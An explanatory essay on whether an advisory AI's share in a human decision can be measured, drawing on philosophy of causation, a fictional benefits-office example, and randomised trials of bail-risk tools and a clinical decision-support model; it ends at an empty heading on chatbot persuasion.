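# Can an AI's contribution to a joint human-machine decision be measured?

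## What would it mean to measure an AI's part in a decision?

An advisory AI recommends, informs or discusses while a person makes the final decision. Measuring its part in that decision means putting a number on how much it contributed to the person's choice. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, drawing on experimental statistics, game theory and information theory, and the resulting numbers do not all mean the same thing.

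Suppose an AI reads each claim for public support and recommends approval or denial to a benefits officer, who can read the file before ruling. On one claim, the AI recommends denial and the officer denies it. The claimant might ask how much of that denial was the AI's. The answer seems to be nearly all of it if the officer signed without opening the file, and almost none if the officer had decided on denial before seeing the recommendation. Most rulings probably fall somewhere in between, and the officer may not know how much the recommendation mattered.

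Public agencies have begun to work in roughly this way. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the state's employment agency was rolling out a Google-run tool that reviews the material from an appeal hearing, checks the relevant law and produces a ruling, which a human referee must then sign. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), from the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, states that referees keep full authority and accountability for the final decision. That tells a claimant who must answer for the ruling, but the agency gives no figure there for how much of the ruling came from the tool. Robles (2026), in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reports a similar assurance from officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs that AI will not replace the people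 who process veterans' claims.

### A case with figures

Suppose the officer rules on 100 claims, and each has a correct answer, the ruling a full review with all the facts would reach. The office and its figures are fictional, so every quantity is known. A real agency would rarely know how its officers would have done on the same files without the AI.

| Quantity | Claims out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Correct under a default rule, with nobody examining the claim | 50 |
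| Correct when the officer decides alone | 70 |
| Correct when the AI decides alone | 80 |
| Correct when the officer decides with the AI's advice | 86 |
| AI recommends approval | 50 |
| Officer overrides the AI | 16 (8 recommended approvals, 8 recommended denials) |
| Overrides that were right | 11 |
| Overrides that were wrong | 5 |

An override is a final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation. The AI alone gets 80 claims right; the 11 good overrides add to that number and the 5 bad ones subtract from it, which leaves 86. The officer also gets 16 more claims right with the AI than without it, which matches the total number of overrides only by coincidence. The default rule is what the office would do if neither the officer nor the AI looked at the file, and methods that divide credit need it as a starting point.

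The table doesn't show how many rulings the AI changed. The officer followed the recommendation on 84 claims, but would presumably have ruled the same way on many of them without it.

The AI's solo score of 80 doesn't measure its part either. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of an AI's information alone, v(A), from the value it adds to what a given person already has, v(A | H). The second can be larger or smaller than the first. In the paper's example, a disease affects 0.1 percent of people, and a human and an AI each catch 70 percent of cases while wrongly flagging 1 percent of healthy people. If only one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient is ill is just 6.5 percent. If their errors are independent, two flags raise it to about 83 percent, so the AI's flag is worth far more to someone who already has the human's. But a very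 accurate AI adds almost nothing if it repeats what the officer had already noticed.

### Decisions, outcomes and kinds of responsibility

The officer's denial is a decision. Whether the claimant then falls behind on the rent is an outcome, which also depends on many other things, such as savings, an appeal or a patient landlord. An AI could therefore play a large part in the denial but a small part in the arrears. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish three things someone can be responsible for: an AI system's outputs, the decisions of people and institutions, and the consequences that follow.

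Changing decisions is also different from making them more accurate. If an AI persuaded the officer to make ten good changes and ten bad ones, a measure based on accuracy would put its contribution at zero, even though it had altered twenty rulings. That result would be right for a manager interested in error rates, but it would leave out the AI's effect on the twenty claimants.

Porter and colleagues distinguish four senses of "responsible", taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility means being a cause of what happened. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as the officer's duty to read the file. Legal liability means being open to a legal sanction, and moral responsibility concerns whether someone authored the event and deserves blame for it. On their account, an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but cannot have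 moral or legal duties, be liable or deserve blame. Any number for the AI's part therefore measures causal responsibility, however people later use it.

Writers disagree about how closely the other senses of responsibility depend on the causal one. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary, though never sufficient, for both liability and moral responsibility. Antony Honoré, in the 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, holds that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility, because employers, for instance, answer for wrongs that their employees commit. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, also allows that someone can bear vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the employer, since somebody did cause the harm,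 though not the party held liable. An agency could likewise be liable for a wrongful denial it did not cause, and a precise figure for the AI's causal part would not remove that liability.

Credit also differs from causation. A student's success in an examination depends on parents, teachers and perhaps a doctor, and Honoré observes that if we attributed it equally to everyone who made it possible, it would no longer be specially the student's. People ordinarily share credit nowhere near that evenly. An officer praised for a shrewd ruling may likewise owe a good deal to the AI, to a trainer and to whoever designed the form.

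Porter and colleagues ask only whether an actor was *a* cause, deliberately avoiding the old debates about which cause mattered most. That is enough to trace who was involved in an accident. But anyone who wants to say that the AI contributed 30 percent, or more than the officer did, has to return to those debates.

### Advice works through the person

Two people pushing a car each apply a force that a gauge could measure, but an AI that advises an officer on a claim has no separate effect of this kind. The AI cannot approve the claim, so its recommendation affects the claimant only through what the officer makes of it. If the officer ignores it, even a good recommendation has no effect.

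*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) sets this structure out formally. For each case the person has an initial judgment, *h*. The AI may offer a recommendation, *ŷ*. The person then accepts it (*a* = 1) or rejects it (*a* = 0), and the final decision is *ŷ* in the first case and *h* in the second. With approval coded as 1 and denial as 0, the final decision *d* is

*d* = *aŷ* + (1 − *a*)*h*.

When the officer and the AI already agree, *h* equals *ŷ* and the decision is the same whatever the officer does with the advice, although the agreement may make the officer more confident or quicker to close the file. When they disagree, the decision depends on *a*, which is the officer's choice, though the AI's stated reasons may have influenced it. One cannot simply add a human part to a machine part here, because the human part is largely what the officer does with the machine's contribution.

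The formula also assumes that *h*, the officer's own judgment, exists. It does if the officer writes down a view before seeing the recommendation. A Nevada referee has heard the evidence and may have formed a view, but a referee who reads the finished draft before deciding might never settle on an independent ruling to compare with it. A researcher would then have to reconstruct the referee's own judgment.

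Human advice raises the same difficulty, which was a problem in law long before advisory AIs existed. Honoré notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that many reasons bear on a decision, and that we can often say advice contributed without being able to show that the person would have acted differently without it. Under some legal doctrines, a second person's free and deliberate choice to intervene breaks the causal link between the first party and the outcome. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman, writing on criminal law, argues instead that a contribution to a harm should count even if it ran through someone else's actions. The officer's signature makes the AI's causal part harder to observe but, if Kaiserman is right, does not by itself make it smaller.

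### Difference made, baseline and share

Michael Moore's later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causation in the law describes the standard legal test as a question about what would have happened without the defendant's act. He suggests that the test appeals to us because we care whether the act made a difference to the world. The same idea applies to advice. The difference a factor makes is how much the decision would have changed if a stated alternative had replaced that factor.

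"The AI's contribution" has no definite meaning without a baseline, which is the alternative the AI is compared with. The gain of 16 correct rulings is measured against the officer working alone. The gain would probably be smaller if the officer had a search engine instead, and it might vanish if the officer could consult an experienced colleague. None of these baselines is the single correct one. A manager deciding whether to renew the contract may want to compare the AI with the cheaper search engine, while a claimant will more likely want to know what an unaided officer would have done.

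A share is a stronger notion than a difference made. It is the portion of a decision or outcome assigned to one party, and all the portions must add up to the whole. Anyone who says the AI did 40 percent of a denial must therefore assign the other 60 percent to other parties. The differences that parties make need not add up this way. Suppose a claim succeeds only because the AI spotted a document and the officer understood what it meant. Removing either contribution would reverse the ruling, so each made the whole difference.

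### Four families of measure

Counterfactual removal measures how the decision would have differed without the AI. Researchers estimate this, as in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), from either the person's answer before the advice arrives or a control group that receives none. The Shapley value divides the credit for a joint result by giving each party its marginal contribution, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. *SAVOIR* (2026) uses it to divide credit among the utterances of a conversation. The information share measures how much uncertainty about the final choice remains once we know the AI's output, and treats the remainder as the human's part. Douer and Meyer (2018) developed it in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, using weapon systems as their example. Process tracing identifies where in the work the AI's influence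 entered, using the record of dialogue and edits together with the person's own account. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) do this in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* with logs of people working alongside chatbots.

These methods also differ in whether they cover many cases or one. Douer and Meyer want an average over future cases, because a designer choosing between two systems needs to know how each will behave in general. The claimant wants to know about one past denial. An officer who contributes a good deal across 100 claims may have contributed nothing to that one.

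### Why anyone wants the number

One reason to measure an AI's part in a decision is to help people judge how much they rely on it. When Kim and colleagues showed ten users an analysis of who had shaped the goals in their chatbot sessions, the users' ratings of the contributions changed by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. The researchers take this as a sign that people misjudge the AI's role. The study is small, and some of the change may reflect deference to an official-looking analysis, but an officer's unaided impression of having "mostly decided it myself" still looks like weak evidence.

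Measuring an AI's part in a decision also matters for oversight. Agencies answer worries about AI by pointing to the human who signs. Douer and Meyer argue that this can mislead, because in their model the human often contributes comparatively little to outcomes, even when they hold major functions. In Nevada, a referee's review can take between 10 and 30 minutes, The Nevada Independent reports, and a computer scientist who examined the project's contract and security documents warned that reviewers could trust the tool too much. The contract requires a 90 percent success rate, as judged by state workers, but that rate doesn't measure whether a referee would catch the tool's errors.

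People also want to measure an AI's contribution so they can assign credit and blame, and their intuitions are a poor substitute for a measure. In the experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to hack bank accounts for profit, and the other did. Participants judged the human more causal and more blameworthy than the AI, whether the human had given the instruction or carried it out. Porter and colleagues worry about the same tendency in real accidents, where the nearest operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" who absorbs blame for failures further up the chain. A measure of causal contribution might correct for this, within limits. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) gives the example of a peer reviewer who submits objections that a model wrote and that the reviewer could not defend. A record can show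 where the objections came from, but whether the reviewer was entitled to delegate them depends on what reviewers owe to authors and editors.

Finally, some laws apply only when an agency has automated a decision to a certain degree. One European Union data-protection rule, for example, covers decisions based solely on automated processing. An officer who overrides 16 of every 100 recommendations clearly has some part in the decisions, and the agency's lawyers would want to know whether that part is large enough that the decisions don't count as solely automated.

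## Does it make sense to say how much of an outcome one cause produced?

Saying that the AI produced a share of a denial assumes that a single outcome can be divided among its causes. Philosophers and biologists have debated that assumption for decades, mostly in relation to genes and environment, and much of what they say also applies to AI advice.

### Forces on a particle and the height of a plant

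In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes two easily confused questions: how much a cause contributed to an effect, and how much difference it made.

For forces on a particle, the two questions have the same answer. Suppose gravity and an electric field push a charged particle in the same direction, with gravity contributing 6 units of acceleration and the field contributing 4. Without gravity, the acceleration would have been 6 units lower, which is the same amount that gravity contributed. Since the two contributions add up to the total, it is reasonable to say that gravity produced 60 percent of the acceleration.

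A corn plant 145 centimetres tall owes its height to its genes and to its environment, which includes soil, water, light and fertiliser. It would not have grown at all if either were missing, so there seems to be no fact about how many of those centimetres came from the genes. A field trial could still measure how much difference this seed made compared with a cheaper one.

Sober explains that causes make separate contributions only when they supply the same kind of thing, as two forces both supply acceleration. If genes and soil each supplied "height particles" that piled up to form the plant, we could count how many came from each, but plants don't grow that way. He also uses the example of a cannon, whose range depends on the angle of the barrel and the charge of powder, neither of which supplies metres of flight. A gunner can work out how much farther the ball would have gone at another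 angle, but not how many metres of the actual shot came from the angle.

Sober argues that additive effects are neither necessary nor sufficient for a local answer, meaning one that depends only on what happened in the case at hand. So he doesn't blame the lack of a local answer on interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, adapts Sober's corn example into a table of fictional heights that shows why additivity is not enough to divide an outcome between its causes. A better grade of seed adds 5 centimetres whatever the fertiliser, and a better grade of fertiliser adds 30 centimetres whatever the seed. The effects are additive, yet we can't tell from the table how much of the tallest plant's 145 centimetres came from its genes. Additivity isn't necessary either. If plants were made of height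 particles, rich soil might lead the genes to supply 70 particles instead of 40. The two factors would then interact, but we could still count the particles the genes supplied in any one plant.

### Variation across a population

Biologists often compare genes with environment using the analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides up the variation in a population. In Northcott's table, plants from the three grades of seed average 115, 110 and 105 centimetres, and plants given the three fertilisers average 140, 110 and 80. The method squares each average's distance from the overall mean of 110, adds up the squares and multiplies the total by 3 to account for the size of the table. The result is 3 × (25 + 0 + 25) = 150 for seed and 3 × (900 + 0 + 900) = 5,400 for fertiliser, so fertiliser accounts for 36 times as much of the variation as seed does.

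The scores depend on which seeds and fertilisers the farmer used, so a score of 97 percent for fertiliser does not mean that it produced 97 percent of any plant's height. The geneticist Richard Lewontin showed in 1974 that extrapolating from such results can be misleading. Northcott explains that they cannot reliably predict what would happen outside the range of conditions in the population studied.

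Sober makes a similar point with two populations that contain the same kind of plant. The heights in this version are invented.

| | Height in population A (cm) | Height in population B (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| The plant as it is | 100 | 100 |
| Same seed, the population's other fertiliser | 60 | 95 |
| Same fertiliser, the population's other seed | 90 | 60 |
| Other seed and other fertiliser | 50 | 55 |

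In population A, switching fertiliser makes the plant 40 centimetres shorter and switching seed makes it 10 centimetres shorter, so fertiliser looks like the bigger influence. In population B the figures are 5 and 40, so seed looks like the bigger influence. The plant grew in the same way in both populations, and only the alternatives in the rest of the field differed.

A benefits agency could make the same mistake. Suppose the same AI gives all its officers the same advice on one test claim, and each officer then rules on the claim. Because the advice doesn't vary, an analysis of variance would attribute all the differences between the rulings to the officers and none to the AI, even if most of the officers had simply signed what it recommended.

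### Strength against a stated contrast

Sober concluded that different sciences apportion causal responsibility in different ways. Northcott thinks one definition covers them all. In the version he gives in *Weighted Explanations in History* (2008), the strength of a cause *C* with respect to an effect *E* is

*E*(*C*₁ & *W*) − *E*(*C*₀ & *W*).

Here *C*₁ is the cause as it actually was, *C*₀ is the baseline, and *W* is the background, which we hold constant. *E* is the size of the effect, or its probability if the effect either happens or doesn't.

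The strength of each cause of the tallest corn plant's height depends on *C*₀, the alternative with which the cause is compared. The environment has a strength of 145 centimetres compared with one in which nothing grows, and the genes have the same strength compared with genes that yield no plant. The plant's fertiliser has a strength of 45 centimetres compared with the average of the other two fertilisers, while its seed has a strength of 7.5 centimetres compared with the average of the other two seeds. Northcott concludes that the same formula captures both the sense in which genes and environment are inseparable and the sense in which fertiliser matters more than seed for this plant.

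This is a good reply to the claim that comparing causes is always meaningless. But it does not let us divide the effect into shares, since two strengths of 145 centimetres cannot be separate portions of one 145-centimetre plant. Northcott sees no paradox, because genes and environment together also have a strength of 145 centimetres, and no cause is credited with more than the whole effect.

Interaction is no special obstacle on this definition either, because a cause can have one strength when another factor is present and a different strength when that factor is absent. In the fictional benefits office, the AI adds 16 correct rulings when the officer is also at work (86 against 70), but 30 when it replaces the default rule, under which nobody examines the claims (80 against 50). The officer adds 6 correct rulings when the AI is also at work (86 against 80) and 20 when replacing the default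 rule (70 against 50). All four figures are correct measures of strength on this definition. Together the officer and the AI gain 36 correct rulings over the default rule, whereas 16 + 6 is 22 and 30 + 20 is 50. Northcott would not see this as a problem, because he does not require strengths to add up to the total.

He applies the formula to the battle of Waterloo, assuming that neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone. Removing either army turns victory into defeat, so the two have equal strength, even if the British had ten times as many men. Both armies can be counted in soldiers, but a shared unit settles the question only if the effect is measured in that unit too, and victory isn't measured in soldiers. Word counts can mislead in the same way, since an AI might draft 900 of the 1,000 words in a ruling while the officer writes the one paragraph that decides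 it.

Coming first or last also doesn't give a cause extra weight, so the AI's advice doesn't matter more just because it preceded the officer's ruling and helped to bring it about. Northcott's example is early funding for a terrorist network, which helps to bring about the later formation of a cell. In his illustrative figures, each raises the probability of an attack from 0.1 to 0.7. They are measured against different backgrounds, because the funding's effects are already in place when the cell forms, but the cell's effects are not in place when the funding arrives. In the benefits office, we would measure the advice's strength as a cause before the officer has decided, and the officer's strength with the advice already given.

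The officer might also have denied the claim anyway. Northcott retells a similar case from Sober, in which Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have fired if Holmes hadn't. Holmes's shot has a strength of 1 compared with neither man firing, and 0 compared with Watson firing instead. Northcott treats these as answers to different questions. He admits that holding Watson's inaction fixed is unusual, since under the philosopher David Lewis's well-known approach to such counterfactuals, Watson would normally shoot. The claimant would probably use an unaided officer as the baseline, and that officer, like Watson, would be free to act.

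The effect needs a contrast as well. Northcott imagines 30 possible government policies, 5 of them radical. Investors' threats rule out the radical ones, and a minister picks one of the remaining 25. The threats explain why the policy isn't radical, and the minister's choice explains why it is this conventional policy and not another. An AI can narrow an officer's options in the same way. Suppose it rules out approving a claim, so the officer can only deny it or ask for more documents. If the officer denies the claim, the AI's restriction explains why the officer didn't approve it, and the officer's choice explains why the officer didn't ask for more documents.

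Estimating these strengths for one denial is harder than defining them. Suppose officers deny 90 percent of similar claims when the AI recommends denial and 60 percent when they have no advice, which gives the advice a strength of 0.3. That figure depends on which claims count as similar. Claims with the same missing document might give a different figure from claims from the same occupation. Northcott acknowledges this difficulty, known as the problem of the reference class, but points out that much of science also relies on single-case probabilities.

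### Does causation come in degrees?

Philosophers also disagree about whether one cause of a particular event can be more of a cause than another. Demirtas (2022) argues in *Causation comes in degrees* that it can. In one of his examples, a tank needs ten gallons of water, and Suzy pours in seven while Timmy pours in three. Both contributions are necessary and neither is enough alone, yet it seems natural to say that Suzy contributed more.

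Opponents of degrees of causation can accept much of this. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, distinguish how much of an effect someone caused from the degree to which they caused it. If one director's negligence loses a company a million dollars and another's loses it a hundred thousand, the first director caused more of the loss. Amounts of water and money are portions of the effect, so these cases meet Sober's condition. Effects with no obvious portions, such as a death or the denial of a claim, are harder.

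One approach to such effects, included in Baron and colleagues' survey, counts how many of the ways an effect came about involve each cause. A set of actions is sufficient if together they guarantee the result, and an action is critical to a sufficient set if the set is no longer sufficient without it. Suppose an office denies a claim whenever a supervisor orders it, or whenever the officer and the AI both mark it for denial. On one claim, the supervisor orders denial and the officer and the AI both mark it. The supervisor is critical to three sufficient sets: the supervisor alone, the supervisor with the officer, and the supervisor with the AI. The officer and the AI are each critical to only one, the officer with the AI. Dividing each count by the total of five gives the supervisor a 60 percent share and the officer and the AI 20 percent each. This calculation is the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf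 index, a measure of voting power; the Shapley value weights the same sets differently.

The index works well for votes but badly for advice. In an ordinary benefits office, the officer's signature is enough to deny a claim, so the AI's recommendation is never critical and its share is zero. The share would stay at zero even if the officer signed everything the AI recommended, because the index counts only who had the power to issue the denial and ignores what led that person to issue it.

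Sartorio argues in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* that any measure of how much a cause contributed faces a problem, because there are two plausible criteria and they can disagree. The necessity criterion measures how close the cause came to being required for the effect, and the sufficiency criterion measures how close it came to being enough. In her example, a cook makes a bean dish with black beans, though any beans would have done, and a little cilantro, which no other herb could replace. The beans contribute more by sufficiency, but the cilantro contributes more by necessity.

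The same clash can arise between two of the officer's denials. In both, the AI recommended denial and the file had a flaw.

| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and flaw together | Denied | Denied |
| Flaw without the recommendation | Approved | Denied |
| Recommendation without the flaw | Approved | Denied |
| Was the recommendation necessary? | Yes | No |
| Was the recommendation sufficient? | No | Yes |

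The AI contributed more to the first denial by the necessity criterion and more to the second by the sufficiency criterion. Sartorio concludes that it makes no sense to ask which contribution was greater overall, and that degrees of causation are an illusion.

Demirtas replies that this inference is hasty. Utilitarian and Kantian principles sometimes disagree about whether an act is right, but hardly anyone infers that rightness is an illusion. The comparison is only partly convincing, because rival moral principles give competing answers to the same question, while necessity and sufficiency seem to answer different ones. Once we know that the recommendation was necessary but not sufficient for the first denial, and sufficient but not necessary for the second, it is hard to see what else there is to know about its contribution.

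Another response is to choose the criterion according to its purpose. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, argue that sufficiency is the better criterion where moral responsibility is at stake. They imagine two companies that dump chemicals into a river, where ten units are just enough to wipe out a species of fish. One dumps nine units and the other one. Both contributions were necessary, so the necessity criterion ranks the companies equally, as would Northcott's treatment of Waterloo, but the first company seems more responsible.

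Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs also consider companies that each dump ten units, which is enough on its own to kill the fish. They argue that adding another such company should not reduce the contribution of those already there. The opposite view commits what Kaiserman calls the "pie fallacy", which treats responsibility as a fixed amount to share out. This is a serious problem for using shares to assign blame, because if the shares must total 100 percent, an agency could reduce the officer's share of a wrongful denial by installing a second AI that makes the same recommendation.

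But each supporter of the winner seems to matter less in an 11–0 victory than in a 6–5 one, an example that Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs discuss from the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. The winner needed every one of those votes in the 6–5 election, but would have won the 11–0 election without any particular one. This is a good reason to keep the necessity criterion for judging whether a voter made a difference, whichever criterion we use for blame.

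### Can one ranking combine the criteria?

Baron and colleagues doubt that any single measure could serve all these purposes. They imagine a philosophy paper whose guiding idea came from author A, who did little else. Author B put in most of the hours, on tasks that somebody else could have done, and author C wrote most of the words. Each of these facts might matter for deciding who deserves thanks or who should do the revisions, but asking who did the most "causing" adds nothing. They call their general strategy "cutting out the middleman". When we assign responsibility, we can appeal directly to whatever makes one action more of a cause than another.

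They also argue that we cannot combine the features into one overall ranking. Their argument uses Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting. Each feature ranks the causes of an event, as a voter ranks candidates, and we want a rule that turns any combination of these rankings into a complete overall ranking. If every feature ranks one cause above another, the overall ranking should too. The order of two causes should depend only on how the features rank those two, and no single feature should always determine the overall ranking. The theorem shows that no rule can meet all these conditions.

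Arrow's theorem applies only to three or more candidates, so it does not rule out ranking just the officer and the AI. But a real denial has other causes, such as the claimant's documents and the design of the form. Even a satisfactory ranking would not give each cause a percentage.

Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, respond that degrees of causation can be useful without a unique measure. A person with diabetes may have low blood glucose because of an insulin dose, breakfast and the previous day's exercise, among other things. To prevent another episode, they need to know which of these mattered most. Existing methods can separately estimate how each factor affected the episode's probability, timing and intensity, and the patient can choose which of those to act on.

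Illari and colleagues also cite experiments in which people systematically rate how much something caused an outcome. Participants sometimes say they are completely confident that a cause was weak, so the ratings don't just measure doubt. But the ratings also reflect how unusual a cause is. If winning a prize requires both rolling a six and tossing heads, people rate the six as more of a cause, although the heads was just as necessary. It is therefore risky to use such ratings to apportion a benefits decision. People might credit an AI that rarely recommends denial with more of a denial than one that recommends it every day, even if both recommendations were equally necessary.

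The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Baron and colleagues accept that probabilities, effort and closeness to necessity all come in degrees, and Illari and colleagues accept that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. They disagree mainly about whether the graded quantities should be called "degrees of causation". Whatever term it uses, an agency that reports one of these quantities should say which one it measured.

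### Advice and judgment

An AI's advice and an officer's judgment can only occasionally be measured in the same unit. Suppose the AI finds $300 of undeclared income in a file, the officer finds another $100, and the agency cuts the payment by $400. The AI found three quarters of the income that led to the cut. It makes sense to call this the AI's share of what the two found, although the officer had to accept the AI's findings before they counted.

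An ordinary approval or denial has no such units. Counting reasons doesn't solve the problem, because even if the AI supplied three of the four reasons in a ruling, the fourth may have decided it. The officer also judges how much weight to give each reason, including the AI's. The effect of the advice therefore depends on the officer's judgment, much as the effect of the cannon's angle depends on the powder, whereas two forces on a particle make separate contributions that can be added.

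So for most denials, there is no answer to what portion of the ruling the AI contributed, but we can say how much difference it made if we state the baseline, the effect we care about and what we are holding fixed. The fictional agency could truthfully report a gain of 16 correct rulings over the officer working alone. That doesn't mean 16 of the 86 correct rulings were the AI's work and the other 70 were the officer's, because the officer reviewed the claims behind those 16 and the AI advised on the rest.

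## How would the decision have differed without the AI?

Counterfactual removal shows that, without the AI, the officer in the fictional benefits office would get 16 fewer rulings right in every 100 overall. It is harder to tell whether the officer would have approved a particular claim without the AI's recommendation. Statisticians write *D*(1) for the officer's ruling on a claim with the advice and *D*(0) for the ruling without it. The advice changed the ruling if the two differ. But the officer rules on each claim only once, so the agency sees one of the two rulings and has to infer the other.

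A randomised trial makes that inference fairly safe for an average across many claims. The agency would show the officer the AI's advice on a randomly chosen half of the claims and withhold it on the rest. With enough claims, the two halves would be alike in everything except the advice, so a difference in accuracy would be the effect of the advice. Suppose the officer is right 86 percent of the time with the advice and 70 percent without it.

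### How many rulings did the advice change?

The trial shows that the AI changed at least 16 rulings in every 100, but not exactly how many. Advice can correct a ruling that would have been wrong or cause an error in one that would have been right. The trial measures only the number of corrections minus the number of new errors, and very different combinations of the two give the same result.

| Claims out of 100 | Fewest changes | Most changes |
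|---|---|---|
| Right with or without the AI | 70 | 56 |
| Repaired (wrong without the AI, right with it) | 16 | 30 |
| Spoiled (right without the AI, wrong with it) | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong with or without the AI | 14 | 0 |
| Rulings changed | 16 | 44 |

In both columns, 86 rulings are correct with the AI and 70 without it. The officer gets 30 claims wrong working alone, so the AI can repair at most 30. With the advice, 14 rulings are wrong, so the AI can have spoiled at most 14. Since the officer can only approve or deny, every changed ruling is either repaired or spoiled, and the number of changed rulings could range from 16 to 44.

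Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves the general version. The share of cases that a change harmed can be no larger than the success rate without the change or the failure rate with it, whichever is smaller. Here those rates are 70 percent and 14 percent, so the limit is 14 percent. A bigger trial would not narrow the range, because it still would not show both rulings on the same claim. In his example, half of users click on a link with a website's old design and half click with the new one, yet the redesign may have changed what every user did or affected nobody.

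Knowing more about the claims can narrow the range. Suppose 10 of the 100 claims depend on a rare rule, and the officer gets 2 of them right with or without the AI. On the other 90, the officer gets 84 right with the AI and 68 without it. The AI could have spoiled at most 2 rulings on the rare-rule claims, because the officer alone got only 2 right. It could have spoiled at most 6 of the others, because only 6 of those are wrong with the AI. The maximum number of spoiled rulings therefore falls from 14 to 8, and the number of changed rulings is between 16 and 32.

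The record of overrides also helps if we assume that advice never pushes the officer away from the ruling it recommends. Whenever the officer overrides the AI, they would then have ruled the same way alone. So the AI did not cause the 5 wrong overrides, and it can have turned a right ruling into a wrong one only in the 9 cases where the officer followed bad advice. On the original figures, that gives a range of 16 to 34 changed rulings. The assumption would fail for an officer who distrusts the AI enough to do the opposite of what it recommends.

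### Trials with judges and clinicians

A trial in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin shows how much an average can conceal. At a first hearing, a judge there decides whether to release an arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment is a scoring formula that uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the arrestee will miss court or commit a new crime, and a further set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse interim data on 1,891 cases. They knew the recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it only in a randomly selected part of them. Their counts give these rates:

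| | Judge without the recommendation | Judge with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail where the formula recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail where the formula recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The recommendation led judges to impose cash bail more often where the formula recommended it and less often where it didn't. These two effects almost cancelled out, so they barely showed in the overall rate of cash bail. Agreement with the recommendation rose by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. If that estimate is right, the recommendation changed at least 5 or 6 decisions in every 100, though nobody can say which arrestees were affected.

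The trial also shows why agreement should not be treated as influence. Judges who saw the recommendation made the same decision as the formula about three quarters of the time, but judges who never saw it did so 70 percent of the time. In the benefits office, the AI changed at most 44 of the 100 rulings, so at least 56 would have been the same without it.

It is harder to establish whether the judges' decisions improved. If a judge demands cash bail, no one learns what the arrestee would have done on a signature bond, so the judge's error rate is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this by using the random assignment, which should give the groups with and without the recommendation about the same proportion of people who would commit a crime on a signature bond. Suppose that, per 100 arrestees, one group has 3 fewer who are released on a signature bond and then commit a crime.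 The judges in that group must have demanded cash bail from 3 more of the people who would have committed one. The same reasoning applies to people who would not have committed a crime. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference between the two groups' error rates without knowing either rate, and they found no significant improvement.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, describe this as the first randomised field trial of such risk assessments in court. They conclude from their review that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. In a laboratory study they cite, participants changed their prediction in 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. But most of the tools in use are fairly simple statistical formulas, so these findings are weak evidence about an AI that reads a whole file and argues for a conclusion.

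*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial in Kenya that tested something closer to that. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and randomised 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without a language model built into the medical record. The model suggested diagnoses and treatments based on what the clinician typed, and showed a red alert if it classified an entry as wrong or dangerous.

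A panel of clinicians rated the treatment plans without knowing which group each record came from. Plans written with the AI had 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate rating, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.34. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the AI group had 0.77 times the odds of failure, but the interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial does not show whether patients did better with the AI.

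Removing the AI can therefore clearly change decisions without detectably changing outcomes. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients get better with little treatment, so better reasoning may have only small effects on their health. The AI may also have improved the notes more than the care. The panel rated what clinicians wrote, and Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly. But in an earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians with access to it made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

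The researchers in Kenya randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician could not realistically switch the AI on and off from one patient to the next. A clinician who has seen its suggestions all morning may remember them in the afternoon. The benefits agency would face the same problem if it randomised claims. An officer who had learned from the AI to check addresses would keep checking them on claims without its advice, so the trial would understate how the office differs from one that never had an AI. If the officer had instead lost the habit of checking, the trial would overstate the difference.

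### Covert and open persuasion by a chatbot

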